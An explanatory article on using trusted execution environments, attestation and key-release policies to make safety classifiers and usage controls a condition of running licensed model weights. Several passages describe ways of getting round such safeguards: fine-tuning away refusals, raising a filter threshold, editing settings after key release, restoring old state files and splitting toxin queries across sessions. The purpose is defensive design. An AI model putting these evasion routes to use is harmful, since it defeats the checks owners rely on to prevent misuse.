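# Requiring safety classifiers and usage controls alongside licensed model weights in attested deployments

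## Licensed model weights, safeguards and attestation

Licensed model weights are the parameters of a proprietary AI model that a developer allows, under certain conditions, to run on someone else's computers, such as those of a cloud company, a defence ministry, or a bank that will not send its records over the internet. A contract can impose these conditions, and server hardware now offers another way to do so, called attested deployment. The developer ships the weights encrypted and releases the decryption key only after cryptographic proof of exactly which program will receive it. Because the developer decides which program qualifies, it can require one that includes a content filter, a cap on requests or an expiry date.

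### Weights and the filters around them

An AI language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, with a recipe for multiplying them together. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines weights as "the parameters that determine how the model generates outputs". The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. To answer a request, a computer converts the text into numbers and multiplies them through the weights, layer by layer, and each multiplication needs the weights' true values. Techniques exist for computing on numbers that stay encrypted throughout, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for the scale and speed that AI services need. The weights must therefore be in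 readable form somewhere whenever the model runs.

Anyone who can copy a model's weights and has a large enough machine can run the model without asking the developer. The developer's filters are usually separate programs, so they are not copied with the weights. The developer's service runs a filter on the user's request before passing it to the model, and again on the model's answer before sending it out. Someone running the model on a private machine can leave out these steps without any hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes publishing filters alongside open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) as worthwhile, but leaves filters off its list of safeguards suited to such models because the holder can easily switch them off.

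Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training stays with the weights because it changes the weights themselves. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that malicious users can undo it by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on examples of their own choosing. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They write that, with enough data and training, this works on any model, so developers can at most make it laborious.

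A developer that hosts its own model has more ways to respond when something goes wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which by Casper and colleagues' count people download more than three million times a month. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do, such as monitoring usage, limiting request rates, revoking access, updating safeguards and withdrawing the model, and finds that the developer can do none of these for a downloaded copy. Licensing encrypted weights is an attempt to keep some of these controls when the model runs on a machine the developer does not operate. The arrangement falls in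 the middle of the spectrum of access described in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which runs from purely internal systems to fully open releases, because the weights leave the developer's premises but are not published.

### Who controls the machine

The model owner is the company that holds the rights to the weights and sets the conditions for their use. The operator runs the machines that serve the model. The customer is the organisation that sends requests to it, and a customer with its own data centre is often also the operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic define similar roles, which they call model owner, data owner and service provider. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, part of a reference design last updated in June 2026, adds the supplier of the security software that runs between them.

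The model's owner, the operator and the customer have little reason to trust one another. According to NVIDIA, the owner cannot be sure that the operator's administrators will not copy the model, the operator cannot be sure that the owner's software will not harm its systems, and the customer worries about what either of them might do with its data. Those who do not control the machine have the most to worry about, because an administrator of an ordinary server can read the memory of any program on it, replace the program, or stop it.

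| Setting | Who controls the machine | What the model owner can still do once the model is running |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's own service | The model owner, though it often rents the hardware from a cloud company | Monitor, change or withdraw anything |
| Partner cloud | The cloud company | Whatever the cloud's product and the contract allow |
| Sovereign or customer site | A state body, the operator it has chosen, or the enterprise itself | Whatever the site's network link and the contract allow |
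| Air-gapped site | The same kinds of operator, with no network connection to the outside | Nothing remotely; changes need physical media or a visit |

In the partner-cloud setting, a cloud company may either rent out bare virtual machines on which the model owner builds its own service, or sell access to the model through its own interface, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google does with Vertex AI. In the second case, the cloud company's staff also run the serving software, so the owner starts from a weaker position.

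A sovereign deployment is one under the legal and operational control of a state or its chosen operator. Private companies have similar reasons to keep the hardware themselves. NVIDIA lists protecting sensitive data, relying less on metered access to a developer's service, and knowing in advance what heavy use will cost. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, already works with the server maker Dell to protect its weights on enterprise premises, and the voice-AI company Deepgram has a comparable arrangement for regulated industries.

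NVIDIA compares three ways to deliver a model. According to NVIDIA, a developer's own online service protects the developer's property, open weights on the customer's machines protect the customer's data, and NVIDIA's hardware protects both. NVIDIA is describing its own product, and the comparison covers only secrecy, not misuse by the customer. A customer who cannot copy the weights may still ask the model for something the owner forbids.

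### Classifiers, usage controls and acceptable-use terms

In the broad sense, a safeguard is any component that limits what people use a model for. Discussions of safeguards tend to treat three things that work quite differently as one.

A safety classifier is a model, either separate from the main one or built into it, that scores prompts or outputs for signs of a prohibited subject, such as nerve agent production, and blocks those that score above a threshold. It lets some harmful requests through and blocks some legitimate ones, and the threshold determines the balance between these errors.

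Usage controls are rules that the software applies while the model is in use, such as a daily quota, an expiry date or a list of permitted users. Most of them do not require judging content. For example, the software can enforce a quota of ten thousand requests a day without error as long as the count is right, whether the requests are harmless or dangerous.

Acceptable-use terms are contract clauses that state what the customer may not use the model for. They can cover any purpose a lawyer can describe, including purposes that leave no trace in the text of a request. They don't prevent misuse by themselves, because someone has to discover the breach and the owner then has to act on it, perhaps by ending the licence. Casper and colleagues similarly classify content-moderation tools as technical measures and acceptable-use policies as nontechnical ones. They also classify customer identity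 checks as nontechnical, and a usage control such as a list of permitted users is only as reliable as the office procedure that produced the list.

An owner can guard against the same danger in all three ways, by forbidding weapons work in the contract, loading a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens, and limiting the model to named staff. If a vendor says that its model "cannot be used for weapons", it is worth asking which of these measures the vendor means.

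### One server, one model, one filter

Suppose a hospital licenses a language model and runs it on its own server, so the hospital is both operator and customer. The model owner agrees on condition that a small classifier checks every request and answer and blocks requests for help making toxins. On an ordinary server, the hospital's administrator could easily delete the classifier without the owner ever knowing. A hardware feature called a trusted execution environment (TEE) changes this.

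A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a computer whose memory even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or change. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the protection holds even against the operating system, and that the hardware disables debugging tools that could be used to watch or alter a running program. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protected area must also include the GPU, and some recent GPUs have the necessary features built in.

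With a TEE in the hospital's server, the owner can attach its condition in a few steps.

1. The owner prepares a software image that contains the serving program and the filter, and computes its measurement. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length that comes out completely different if anyone alters a single byte of the software or settings. The owner files this string as a reference value, a measurement approved in advance.
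2. The owner encrypts the weights, sends the encrypted file to the hospital, and gives the key to a key broker, the service that will decide whether to hand it over. The software image contains no secrets, so the hospital can inspect it.
3. The hospital starts the image inside the TEE. The hardware, or startup code that the hardware has already checked, measures the image before it runs.
4. A verifier, which is a service that checks such measurements for the key broker, sends the server a random number. The hardware returns a signed statement containing the measurements and that number. This is attestation. The random number prevents the hospital from replaying a statement it recorded on some earlier day.
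5. The verifier checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. The key broker applies the key-release policy, the list of conditions the evidence must meet. If it meets them, the broker sends the key in a form that only this TEE can open. The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts to answer requests.

Published designs give much more detail, including where the key broker should run. In the one-server version in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the key service runs on the customer's premises.

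If the administrator deletes the line of code that calls the filter and restarts the server, the program's measurement no longer matches the reference value, so the verifier rejects it and the broker withholds the key. The altered program would still work, but the hospital cannot read the model file without the key. In this way, the owner makes the filter a condition of using the model. A TEE does not prevent the operator from switching the machine off, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the operator remains trusted for availability. The same page excludes physical attacks and several other routes of attack from the design's protections.

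The scheme depends on what the measurements cover, because attestation proves nothing about anything else. If the filter's blocking threshold is part of the image, the administrator cannot change it without changing the hash. But if the program reads the threshold from an ordinary settings file on the hospital's disk, the administrator can raise it until the filter blocks nothing, and the attestation will look the same. A released key also stays usable until the program gives it up. To address this, the owner can grant a lease, which permits use of the key for a limited period, after which the software must attest again.

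The scheme predates its use for AI safeguards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, lists protecting a machine-learning model among its standard use cases. A manufacturer releases the model, or the key to it, only to a device that has passed attestation, and may want to keep the model's details even from the customer who bought the device. In the document's terms, the hospital's server is the attester, the signed statement is evidence, and the key broker is the relying party, because it relies on the verifier's result. In corporate governance, "attestation" can also mean a document certifying that a model is fair or that the company has approved its use, which is a very different kind of assurance from a signed hash. RAND uses the word in the governance sense on the same page that explains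 TEEs.

### Software loaded and uses forbidden

NVIDIA says, "Attestation is the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable." This is fair for an agreement about which software runs, because the hospital promised to run the filter and can't get the model without running it. But licences usually include other promises too.

People could breach a licence's acceptable-use terms even on a machine whose attestation is flawless. Suppose a hospital's licence prohibits using the model to help produce a toxin, letting anyone outside the hospital's staff use it, and refusing a patient treatment based on the model's output alone. The attestation measurement proves that the toxin filter was loaded, but not that the filter recognises every dangerous question. The software could require a password to enforce the staff-only term, but a nurse could share a password with an outsider. The third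 term concerns a conversation between doctor and patient, and no program on the server takes part in it.

Birkholz and colleagues write that attestation can show a system to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'". The model owner defines "good" by approving reference values, and can define it only in terms of software properties. A measurement identifies the program that the operator loaded, whereas acceptable-use terms govern what people do with the program's answers. The central question in licensing weights on these conditions is how many of those terms can be turned into requirements on the software, and who checks compliance with the rest.

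## Which acceptable-use terms measured software can enforce in theory

Suppose the hospital's server has passed attestation, and the model owner wants to conclude that nobody is using the model to help make a toxin. Attestation alone does not support that conclusion. The full argument has six premises, and the hardware supplies only the first:

1. A program with an approved measurement started inside a genuine TEE.
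2. That program does what the owner believes it does, which includes passing every request and answer through the toxin filter.
3. The filter recognises requests for help with toxins.
4. Nobody can reach the model except through that program.
5. The people sending requests are people the licence allows.
6. Any forbidden use would show in the text of a request or an answer.

Any of the last five can be false while the attestation remains valid.

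### What a valid attestation establishes

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a proposal for checking how AI systems assess grant applications, treats a passed attestation as evidence that the machine launched the approved software in a genuine TEE. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) notes that attestation certifies which software is installed but does not guarantee anything about what the device computes afterwards. It also describes a stronger technique, proof of execution, in which the hardware also attests that a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output.

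*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to safety filters. A filter and a small wrapper program run inside a TEE, and everything that goes into or out of an AI agent passes through the wrapper. For each answer, the hardware signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the question and the answer. A user who recomputes these values can verify that the answer came from that wrapper and its filter. A model owner usually doesn't receive these signatures, because the conversation is between the hospital and the model, so the owner relies on having released the key only to an approved program.

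Cryptographers define this kind of guarantee as a game that an attacker should almost never win. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for an attested relay that passes messages between AI agents and model providers. In one game, the attacker controls the host machine and tries to make the remote party accept an output that the loaded program would not have produced from that input. In another, the attacker tries to forge a signed statement for a combination of measurement, input and output that no TEE ever produced. Both games test only whether the program ran as written, so a program with a useless filter could still meet both definitions. Xie and colleagues call this "code identity, not benignity". They add that a measurement indicates good code only if someone has audited the source and can rebuild the same image from it. The party checking the attestation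 also needs correct software, because a verifier that accepts any measurement provides no protection.

### From the program's identity to its behaviour

Haldar, Chandra and Franz pointed out in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004) that a remote party wants to know whether a program follows some security policy, and rarely cares whether a machine is running one exact version of, say, an email program. Attestation certifies only the exact program file, so the remote party has to trust the program's author to have followed the policy.

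Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a demonstration around Private Cloud Compute, Apple's attested server system. One of Apple's features sends it raw photographs to authenticate, and the server program has to process them in readable form. The user's device accepts a server under a rule that amounts to this:

accept(B) = the attestation of m(B) is valid AND m(B) is on the approved list

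Here B is the program on the server and m(B) is its measurement. The user cares about something the rule does not cover, such as whether B keeps anything derived from their photograph. Husain and Nguyen wrote two programs and put the measurements of both on the approved list. Both processed the photograph and returned it, but the second also kept a gradient, an intermediate result used in training AI models. Over 27 photographs, both programs passed the same checks and returned byte-for-byte identical files. From the roughly 48 kilobytes that the second program kept, they rebuilt its 64-by-64-pixel input almost exactly.

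The experiment ran on a simulation, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple keeps anything. The two programs had different measurements, so an approved list containing only the honest program would have excluded the other. The attestation worked correctly throughout, and the error was approving the second program.

In model licensing, the size of this problem depends on who wrote the serving software. If the model owner wrote it, the owner can read the source, and the remaining risk is mostly ordinary bugs. If a partner cloud wrote it, the owner may be approving the hash of a program it has never read. The hospital has the same problem with the owner's program, because it may be able to inspect the image but still not know everything it does.

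Jin and colleagues warn that an ordinary bug in the wrapper might let the agent run its own commands inside the TEE and skip the filter. The measurement would not change, because the bug was already in the approved code. They suggest accepting only text prompts, not executable code, from the agent's developer. That would restrict a hospital that wants to connect its own tools to a licensed model.

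### Attesting properties instead of hashes

Two proposals from 2004 tried to attest what a program does instead of which program it is. In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble wanted machines to attest properties of their behaviour, such as keeping processes strictly separate or complying with privacy law. They were concerned partly that a film or music company could shut out Linux users by accepting only a few well-known configurations. Identifying software by its hash also made maintenance difficult, because a security patch changes the measurement and makes data locked to the old measurement unreadable. Under their scheme, any configuration with the required property would get access.

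Ideally, a component in the machine would determine the software's properties itself. Sadeghi and Stüble judged this "difficult, if not impossible" in practice, so they replaced the component with a trusted third party, which evaluates each configuration in advance and signs a certificate linking its hash to a property. If the third party certifies that a patched system has the same property as the old one, the machine can transfer its keys to the patched system. Certificates work less well when someone finds a bug in a certified configuration, because everyone then has to learn that the certificate is no longer valid. Sadeghi and Stüble mention short validity periods as a simple but unsatisfying answer.

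Haldar and colleagues proposed checking behaviour directly with a trusted virtual machine, a program that runs other programs in a portable form such as Java bytecode and can therefore analyse or monitor them. They tested it on a simplified file-sharing network, in which clients could disrupt others by misreporting their addresses or the files they held. The server sent each client's virtual machine a small checker, which confirmed that the address in each outgoing message was the client's own and that the file existed. Five thousand message exchanges took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checker. Any client software that sent accurate information would pass, whoever had written it. Bechtold (2005), in *Property-based Remote Attestation*, noted that both proposals also aimed to spare users from revealing their detailed configuration.

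Hash comparison is still the normal method more than twenty years later. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, finds it in Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines, in Intel's smaller enclaves, and in the containers that cloud software runs in. One reason is that both proposals still rely on hashes. The trusted virtual machine and its libraries need a signed hash, or the user could replace them with versions that give false results. The third party's certificates are in effect a labeled list of hashes. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large generative models, describes the same arrangement, in which a verifier gets the reference values for a property from a trusted authority and checks whether the machine's measurement is among them.

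The properties that people want are also hard to compute. Haldar and colleagues acknowledged that most existing analyses protected a host from malicious code, whereas a remote server needs to check whether a program obeys some high-level rule. Sadeghi and Stüble wrote that not even content companies could formally specify the properties they demanded. "Refuses to help make toxins" is harder than either case, because no formal definition of a dangerous request exists to check a classifier against, and a classifier's behaviour depends on learned numbers that are difficult to analyse.

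Hashes are also less troublesome for licensed model servers than they were for personal computers. Haldar and colleagues observed that users may install any subset of the available patches, so ten independent patches allow 1,024 versions of a program. They thought the list of versions was manageable for closed systems such as cash machines, where versions follow one another in order. A licensed model server is more like a cash machine, because the owner can ship one image and approve a few versions of it.

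In Imamura's design, an auditing program inside a TEE tests the secret source code and signs the results together with the code's hash. A second program, also in a TEE, compiles the same code and signs the link between the source and the compiled program's measurement. The verifier can then connect the running software to the audit results without reading the code. Imamura's prototype ran one security scanner on Python code. The value of a certificate depends on the test, since a formal proof holds under its stated assumptions, while fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, shows only that no failure appeared during the run. A developer could also run many audits and publish the favourable ones, so Imamura advises the verifier to prescribe the tests.

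The method can audit material other than source code, and Imamura lists language-model weights as one alternative. A certificate could therefore report a safety classifier's score on a fixed set of test prompts. The score would give the owner more information than a hash does, but people at the hospital will type different prompts from those in the test.

### Accuracy, other routes and identity

Even a correct program depends on the classifier's accuracy, and the content filter that Jin and colleagues tested missed nearly half of the unsafe examples. Their design also requires the filter to be public so that users can check the measurement themselves, which lets a malicious developer study it to find prompts that defeat it. Jin and colleagues therefore say that proof of a guardrail should not be advertised as proof of safety. If a licence lets the hospital inspect the filter, its staff could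 likewise try different wordings on a private copy until one got through, and the owner would have no record of the attempts.

Attestation also covers only the program that produced it, and another program may have access to the same model. For instance, the owner may have approved an unfiltered test version during installation and forgotten to remove it from the list of reference values. The hospital could start this version, pass attestation and receive the key. The owner can prevent this by keeping the list short, but then safety depends on the owner's record-keeping as well as the hospital's hardware.

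The program can check that a login token carries a valid signature, but it can't confirm who is using the token. A server outside the TEE may have issued it, and its holder can lend it as easily as a password.

### Usage control

Computer scientists have studied rules of this type under the name usage control. Ordinary access control usually decides only whether someone may open a file. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) extended that decision to the whole period of use, including use on a machine that the file's provider does not run. Park and Sandhu wanted one model to cover access control, digital rights management (the technology that restricts copying of films and music) and the protection of personal data.

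In Park and Sandhu's usage control model, a decision can depend on authorisations, obligations and conditions. Authorisations compare attributes of the user and of the thing used, such as a doctor's role and an AI model's security label. Obligations are acts the user must perform, such as accepting terms or agreeing to supply usage logs. Conditions are facts about the surroundings, such as the time, the location or whether the system is under attack. The software can check each of these before or during use. The usage control model represents quotas by letting use change an attribute, as when each request reduces a remaining allowance. A lease on a decryption key also fits, because it makes the software qualify again during use. Park and Sandhu noted that this sort of ongoing authorisation was rarely implemented at the time.

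They deliberately left open how to enforce the rules on the user's machine. Attestation offers an answer because it lets the provider check that the enforcing software is present. *A Trustworthy Usage Control Enforcement Framework* (Neisse, Pretschner and Di Giacomo, 2013) combines usage control with trusted-computing technology and automatically converts written policies into enforcement mechanisms. Precise rules are still hard to write, and *Specifying a Usage Control System* identifies continuing checks, obligations and simultaneous requests as sources of difficulty.

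Park and Sandhu also note in a footnote that attributes must be up to date and come from a trusted source. Attestation guarantees neither, so a program in a TEE can correctly apply a staff-only rule to a staff list that is six months old or false.

In later research on distributed usage control, where data passes between organisations, an obligation is controllable if the provider can prevent a breach. It is observable if the provider can only detect a breach, in which case the provider can attach a consequence such as a penalty. For any other obligation, the provider has to trust the recipient to comply. Limits on the purpose of use often fall into this last group.

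A provider can sometimes replace an obligation it cannot observe with a weaker one it can observe. The replacement is sound only if breaking it always means breaking the original. Suppose a licence forbids using answers to train a rival model, and the provider treats more than 50,000 requests a day as a breach. This rule is unsound because a busy hospital might send 60,000 harmless requests a day. Exceeding the limit may still be a useful reason to ask questions.

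### Twelve terms, clause by clause

Google's service terms for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a version of its cloud for isolated sites, contain many restrictions of the kind a model owner would want to enforce. Nine of the terms below come from that document, including one that it gives as an example of a limit Google may set. Two come from the hospital's licence, and the limit to one country is an added example. The last column lists what the owner would still have to take on trust.

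| How far software can enforce it | Term | What a program at the model could do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| By measured code alone | No help with making toxins (hospital) | Score requests and answers, and block high scores | Requests that the filter misses or wrongly blocks |
| By measured code alone | No prompting the model to discover its training data (Google) | Block prompts and answers that resemble extraction | Requests that the filter misses or wrongly blocks |
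| By measured code alone | Only certain tools, as a possible "scope of use" limit (Google) | Refuse any tool missing from a list in the image | Misuse of a permitted tool |
| With a trusted outside fact | Only the customer's employees, agents and subcontractors (Google) | Check each login against a list | Whether the list is right, and who is typing |
| With a trusted outside fact | Only the customer's pre-approved systems, if not on hardware from Google (Google) | Let the key broker accept only listed processors | Whether the list matches the written approval |
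| With a trusted outside fact | No online service aimed at, or likely to attract, people under 18 (Google) | Require an age check for each user | Whether the ages are true, and whom the service attracts |
| With a trusted outside fact | Use only in one country | Compare a reported location with the permitted one | Whether the user is really there |
| With a trusted outside fact | Stop use and delete all copies when the subscription ends (Google) | Stop answering after a set date | Whether the clock is right and the copies are gone |
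| Not by software at the model | No clinical use, though scheduling is allowed (Google) | Block obvious requests for a diagnosis | Why someone wants a summary of a patient's notes |
| Not by software at the model | No use of answers to create or improve similar models (Google) | Limit the number of answers | What the customer does with saved answers |
| Not by software at the model | No publishing of benchmark results without the details needed to repeat the test (Google) | Nothing | What the customer publishes |
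| Not by software at the model | A person must review any refusal of treatment (hospital) | Ask the user to confirm a review | Whether anyone carried out the review |

Attestation helps most in the first three rows, where the owner can put the whole rule in the image. The tool list has no error rate in the ordinary sense, because a tool is either on the list or not. But the list controls only which tools the model can use. An agent with permission to send email can email anything to anyone, so other safeguards have to control how the model uses its tools.

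The terms in the next five rows depend on facts that someone must supply, and it matters who supplies them. If the owner supplies the list of approved processors, the operator cannot change it. The list is needed because the same image produces the same measurement on anyone's genuine hardware, so the measurement alone would not distinguish the hospital's server from another company's. If the hospital supplies the staff list, the owner relies on the party that the rule restricts. A country limit usually depends on a network address. Park and Sandhu cite the network address as a case where the designer must choose whether it describes the user or the user's surroundings. A request relayed through another office may arrive with a misleading address.

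Google's rule on minors depends partly on whether a website is "directed towards" young people. Even perfect age checks could not determine this, because it depends on the site's design and advertising. That part of the rule therefore belongs with the last four rows, where the relevant facts arise after the model has answered or never appear in its input. For several of these restrictions, Google reserves the right to suspend the service if it suspects a breach, which is a contractual remedy.

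### Could a classifier infer the purpose?

The last four terms might seem easier to enforce with a better classifier. A person who reads a whole conversation can often guess the writer's purpose, and a language model can also read the conversation and any attached documents.

People can send the same words for different reasons. Suppose the hospital's staff send the request "Summarise this patient's notes" a thousand times, with identical notes each time, and 300 of those requests are for a clinical decision that the licence forbids. The classifier receives the same input every time, so allowing the request lets through 300 breaches, and blocking it refuses 700 legitimate requests. In general, if a share p of identical requests has a forbidden purpose, any classifier is wrong at least min(p, 1 − p) of the time. Choosing at random does not improve on this.

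Context can lower that figure by separating the cases. If each request also names the department, the classifier might learn that nearly all the forbidden requests come from one ward. But the hospital's own systems supply this context, and someone hiding a purpose can omit the department or give a false one. Purpose, like age and country, therefore needs a trusted source.

Automated agents are a more promising case because they act through software that can record what they do. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system for AI agents on supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit limits derived from its authorised job. A hospital could similarly let an agent book appointments and stop it when it opens laboratory results. These checks can catch an agent that departs from its stated job, but not a person who states a false job or copies the agent's answer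 onto paper and uses it elsewhere.

Splitting a task across sessions makes a user's purpose even harder to infer. Someone who wants a toxin might ask about an ingredient on Monday, a purification method on Wednesday, and storage the next week from a colleague's account. Each question could come from a chemistry student. A classifier that scores each session separately may score all three below its threshold, even if it would have blocked the same questions in one conversation.

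To connect the questions, the program needs a memory that lasts across sessions and a reliable way to link accounts to people. Kelbert and Pretschner's *Decentralized Distributed Data Usage Control* describes the general problem with rules such as "not more than three employees may ever read this document". If people can read the document on several systems, no single system can apply the rule from its own records. A central monitor could combine the records, but this requires heavy communication. That may be practical for a hospital with two model servers, but isolated sites have no connection for sharing records.

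The memory also has to survive a restart, so the program must store it, typically encrypted on the operator's disk. Xie and colleagues note that a program that saves its state this way has to guard against a host that restores an older version. An operator who put back last week's file would give the classifier a valid history with Monday's and Wednesday's questions missing. The hospital could also legitimately object to the program recording what each member of staff asked. Keeping the record inside the TEE and away from the owner answers part of that objection.

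Even a complete history may have an innocent explanation, and the limit of min(p, 1 − p) applies to whole histories as well as single requests. A person can also send one of the three questions to an open-weight model at home, where the owner's software has no record of it.

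## How published designs tie the release of a decryption key to the serving software

A limit built into the serving software works only if the operator cannot run the model with other software. The most detailed public designs for preventing this with large models come from NVIDIA. One puts the model in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, running inside a TEE. The other is for sites that use Kubernetes, widely used software for distributing programs across a group of machines. It puts the model in a container, a package of a program and the files it needs, and runs the container inside a small confidential virtual machine.

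### From the build to the first request

In the virtual-machine design, the model owner first builds the guest image, which is the virtual machine's disk and startup files. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* lists its contents as the inference server (the program that runs the model), the program that requests attestation, startup logic, GPU libraries, certificate setup, and a check that the service is running. The owner disables remote login. The encrypted weights can be included in the image, kept on encrypted storage, or downloaded after startup. The owner then signs the image, writes the key-release policy, and uploads the policy and the keys to a key management service on the customer's premises.

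The operator prepares the host, switches the GPUs to confidential-computing mode and launches the image. During startup, the machine measures the operating system, the drivers, the inference server and any settings that matter to the policy. The verifier issues a nonce, a fresh random number that prevents replay of old evidence. The attestation program in the guest then collects evidence from the processor, the GPUs and the guest, all tied to that nonce.

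Different companies may check different parts of this evidence. Intel describes two independent verifiers, its own service for the processor's TEE and NVIDIA's for the GPU. NVIDIA's service compares the GPU's evidence with a stored set of correct measurements, which establishes that the GPU is in a known good state but does not verify a content filter. The owner has to supply the reference values for its own software.

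The verifier rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware, revoked certificates and disabled security features. If everything matches, the key broker confirms the requester's identity and sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel. The service can then start.

NVIDIA also specifies how to test the arrangement before anyone uses a real key. Its *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* has the operator request a harmless sample key with an unapproved image, with a GPU outside confidential mode, with expired certificates, and with altered launch settings, including a different number of virtual processors. The broker must refuse each request. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires the system to "fail closed", withholding the key whenever evidence, reference values or policy do not match.

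### A key-release policy for the hospital

Here is a policy that the model owner might write for the hospital. It is an invented example in plain notation, with shortened hashes.

```
Release the key "hospital-model" only if:
  guest image            = 7c1e…
  inference server       = a09b…
  classifier weights     = 52d4…
  threshold file         = e8f1…   (blocks toxin scores above 0.80)
  TEE debug mode         = off
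  GPU confidential mode  = on
  nonce                  = the one issued for this request
```

In this example, the inference server, the classifier and the threshold file are on a second disk, so the guest image's hash covers only the operating system and the startup program. The startup program hashes each of the three files before opening it and adds the result to a register that software can extend but not overwrite. The processor signs a statement containing the guest image's hash, the debug setting and the register's value, and the GPU signs a statement of its own mode.

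The three lines below the first therefore depend on it. If the policy did not name the guest image, the administrator could write a new startup program that loaded a weaker classifier and reported the approved hash. The verifier would receive a valid signature, and all the values would match.

The debug and GPU lines are there because the host could read the weights if either setting were wrong.

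The policy does not yet identify the hospital, because measurements alone cannot do so. The design in NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* solves this by including the requester's identity in the key-release request.

### Raising one threshold

Suppose the hospital's administrator finds the filter too strict and raises its threshold from 0.80 to 0.99, so that it blocks only the most blatant requests.

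1. The administrator edits the threshold file on the second disk and restarts the virtual machine. It starts normally, because a TEE will run unapproved software.
2. The startup program hashes the edited file and gets 31aa… instead of e8f1….
3. The attestation program obtains a nonce, and the hardware signs evidence that contains the new hash. The signature is valid, since the hardware is genuine and the evidence is accurate.
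4. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and finds one mismatch.
5. The key broker refuses the key. NVIDIA's failure table calls for a message to the operator with a reason code for the mismatch, and for a key-release denial that gives the key's identifier, the policy version and the requester's identity.
6. The model file stays encrypted, and the service never begins to answer requests.

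The administrator could next edit the startup program so that it reports e8f1… whatever the file contains, but this changes the guest image's measurement.

An attacker might succeed by editing the file after the broker has released the key, if the server rereads its settings while running. The defence is to keep checking the disk during operation. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists the Linux feature dm-verity in the guest kernel of the Kubernetes design. In its usual form, dm-verity divides a disk into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each block, then groups the hashes into blocks and hashes those, until a single root hash remains. Each block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so four layers are enough to reduce the 24 million or so blocks of a 100-gigabyte disk to one root.

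The kernel checks each disk block it reads against the hash tree, so an edited threshold file causes a read error. If the measured startup settings include the root hash, changing one digit on the disk also changes the measurement at the next start. An owner could then replace the three file hashes with one root hash, but separate hashes let the administrator see which file caused the refusal.

These protections cover the threshold only if it is in a measured file. On Kubernetes, operators often pass settings through environment variables or ConfigMaps, both of which they control. NVIDIA warns that these settings can be manipulated unless the key broker delivers them as sealed secrets.

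A hash check also can't tell a weaker filter from a stronger one. If the hospital lowered the threshold to 0.60 to block more, the broker would refuse in exactly the same way. The owner can allow for this by having the server accept a second threshold from the hospital and apply the lower of the two:

effective threshold = min(0.80, hospital's threshold)

The hospital's number can stay outside the measured file because that file caps the result at 0.80, whatever value the hospital chooses.

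### The same condition in four key services

Several existing key services can apply such conditions. They differ in where the owner writes the condition and how precisely it identifies the software.

| Service | Where the owner writes the condition | Example of a condition | What the example establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Secure Key Release | In a release policy attached to the key | `x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-compliance-status` equals `azure-compliant-cvm` | The machine is a confidential virtual machine that meets Azure's requirements |
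| Google Confidential Space | In the identity rules that control access to the key | `assertion.submods.container.image_digest == 'sha256:…'` | The machine is running one exact container image |
| AWS Key Management Service (KMS), with Nitro Enclaves | In the key's access policy | `kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR0` equals a given hash | The enclave, Amazon's form of TEE, started from one exact image |
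| Confidential Containers key broker | In a policy written in the Rego language | `input["submods"]["cpu0"]["ear.status"] == "affirming"` | The verifier judged the processor's evidence acceptable |

The Azure condition would not be enough for the hospital's licence, because any program can run in a compliant virtual machine. For container services, Azure can also check the `x-ms-sevsnpvm-hostdata` claim, which holds the hash of a policy listing the permitted containers. The owner could build the classifier and its threshold into one of those containers.

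Neither the Google nor the AWS condition has a separate field for a blocking threshold, so the owner would put the threshold inside the image, where the image's hash covers it. In Google's service, an image's author can state which environment variables the operator may change at launch, and should leave the threshold off that list. A second Google condition, `assertion.dbgstat == 'disabled-since-boot'`, excludes machines in debug mode. On AWS, an enclave started in debug mode reports zeros in place of its measurements, so it fails any comparison with a real hash.

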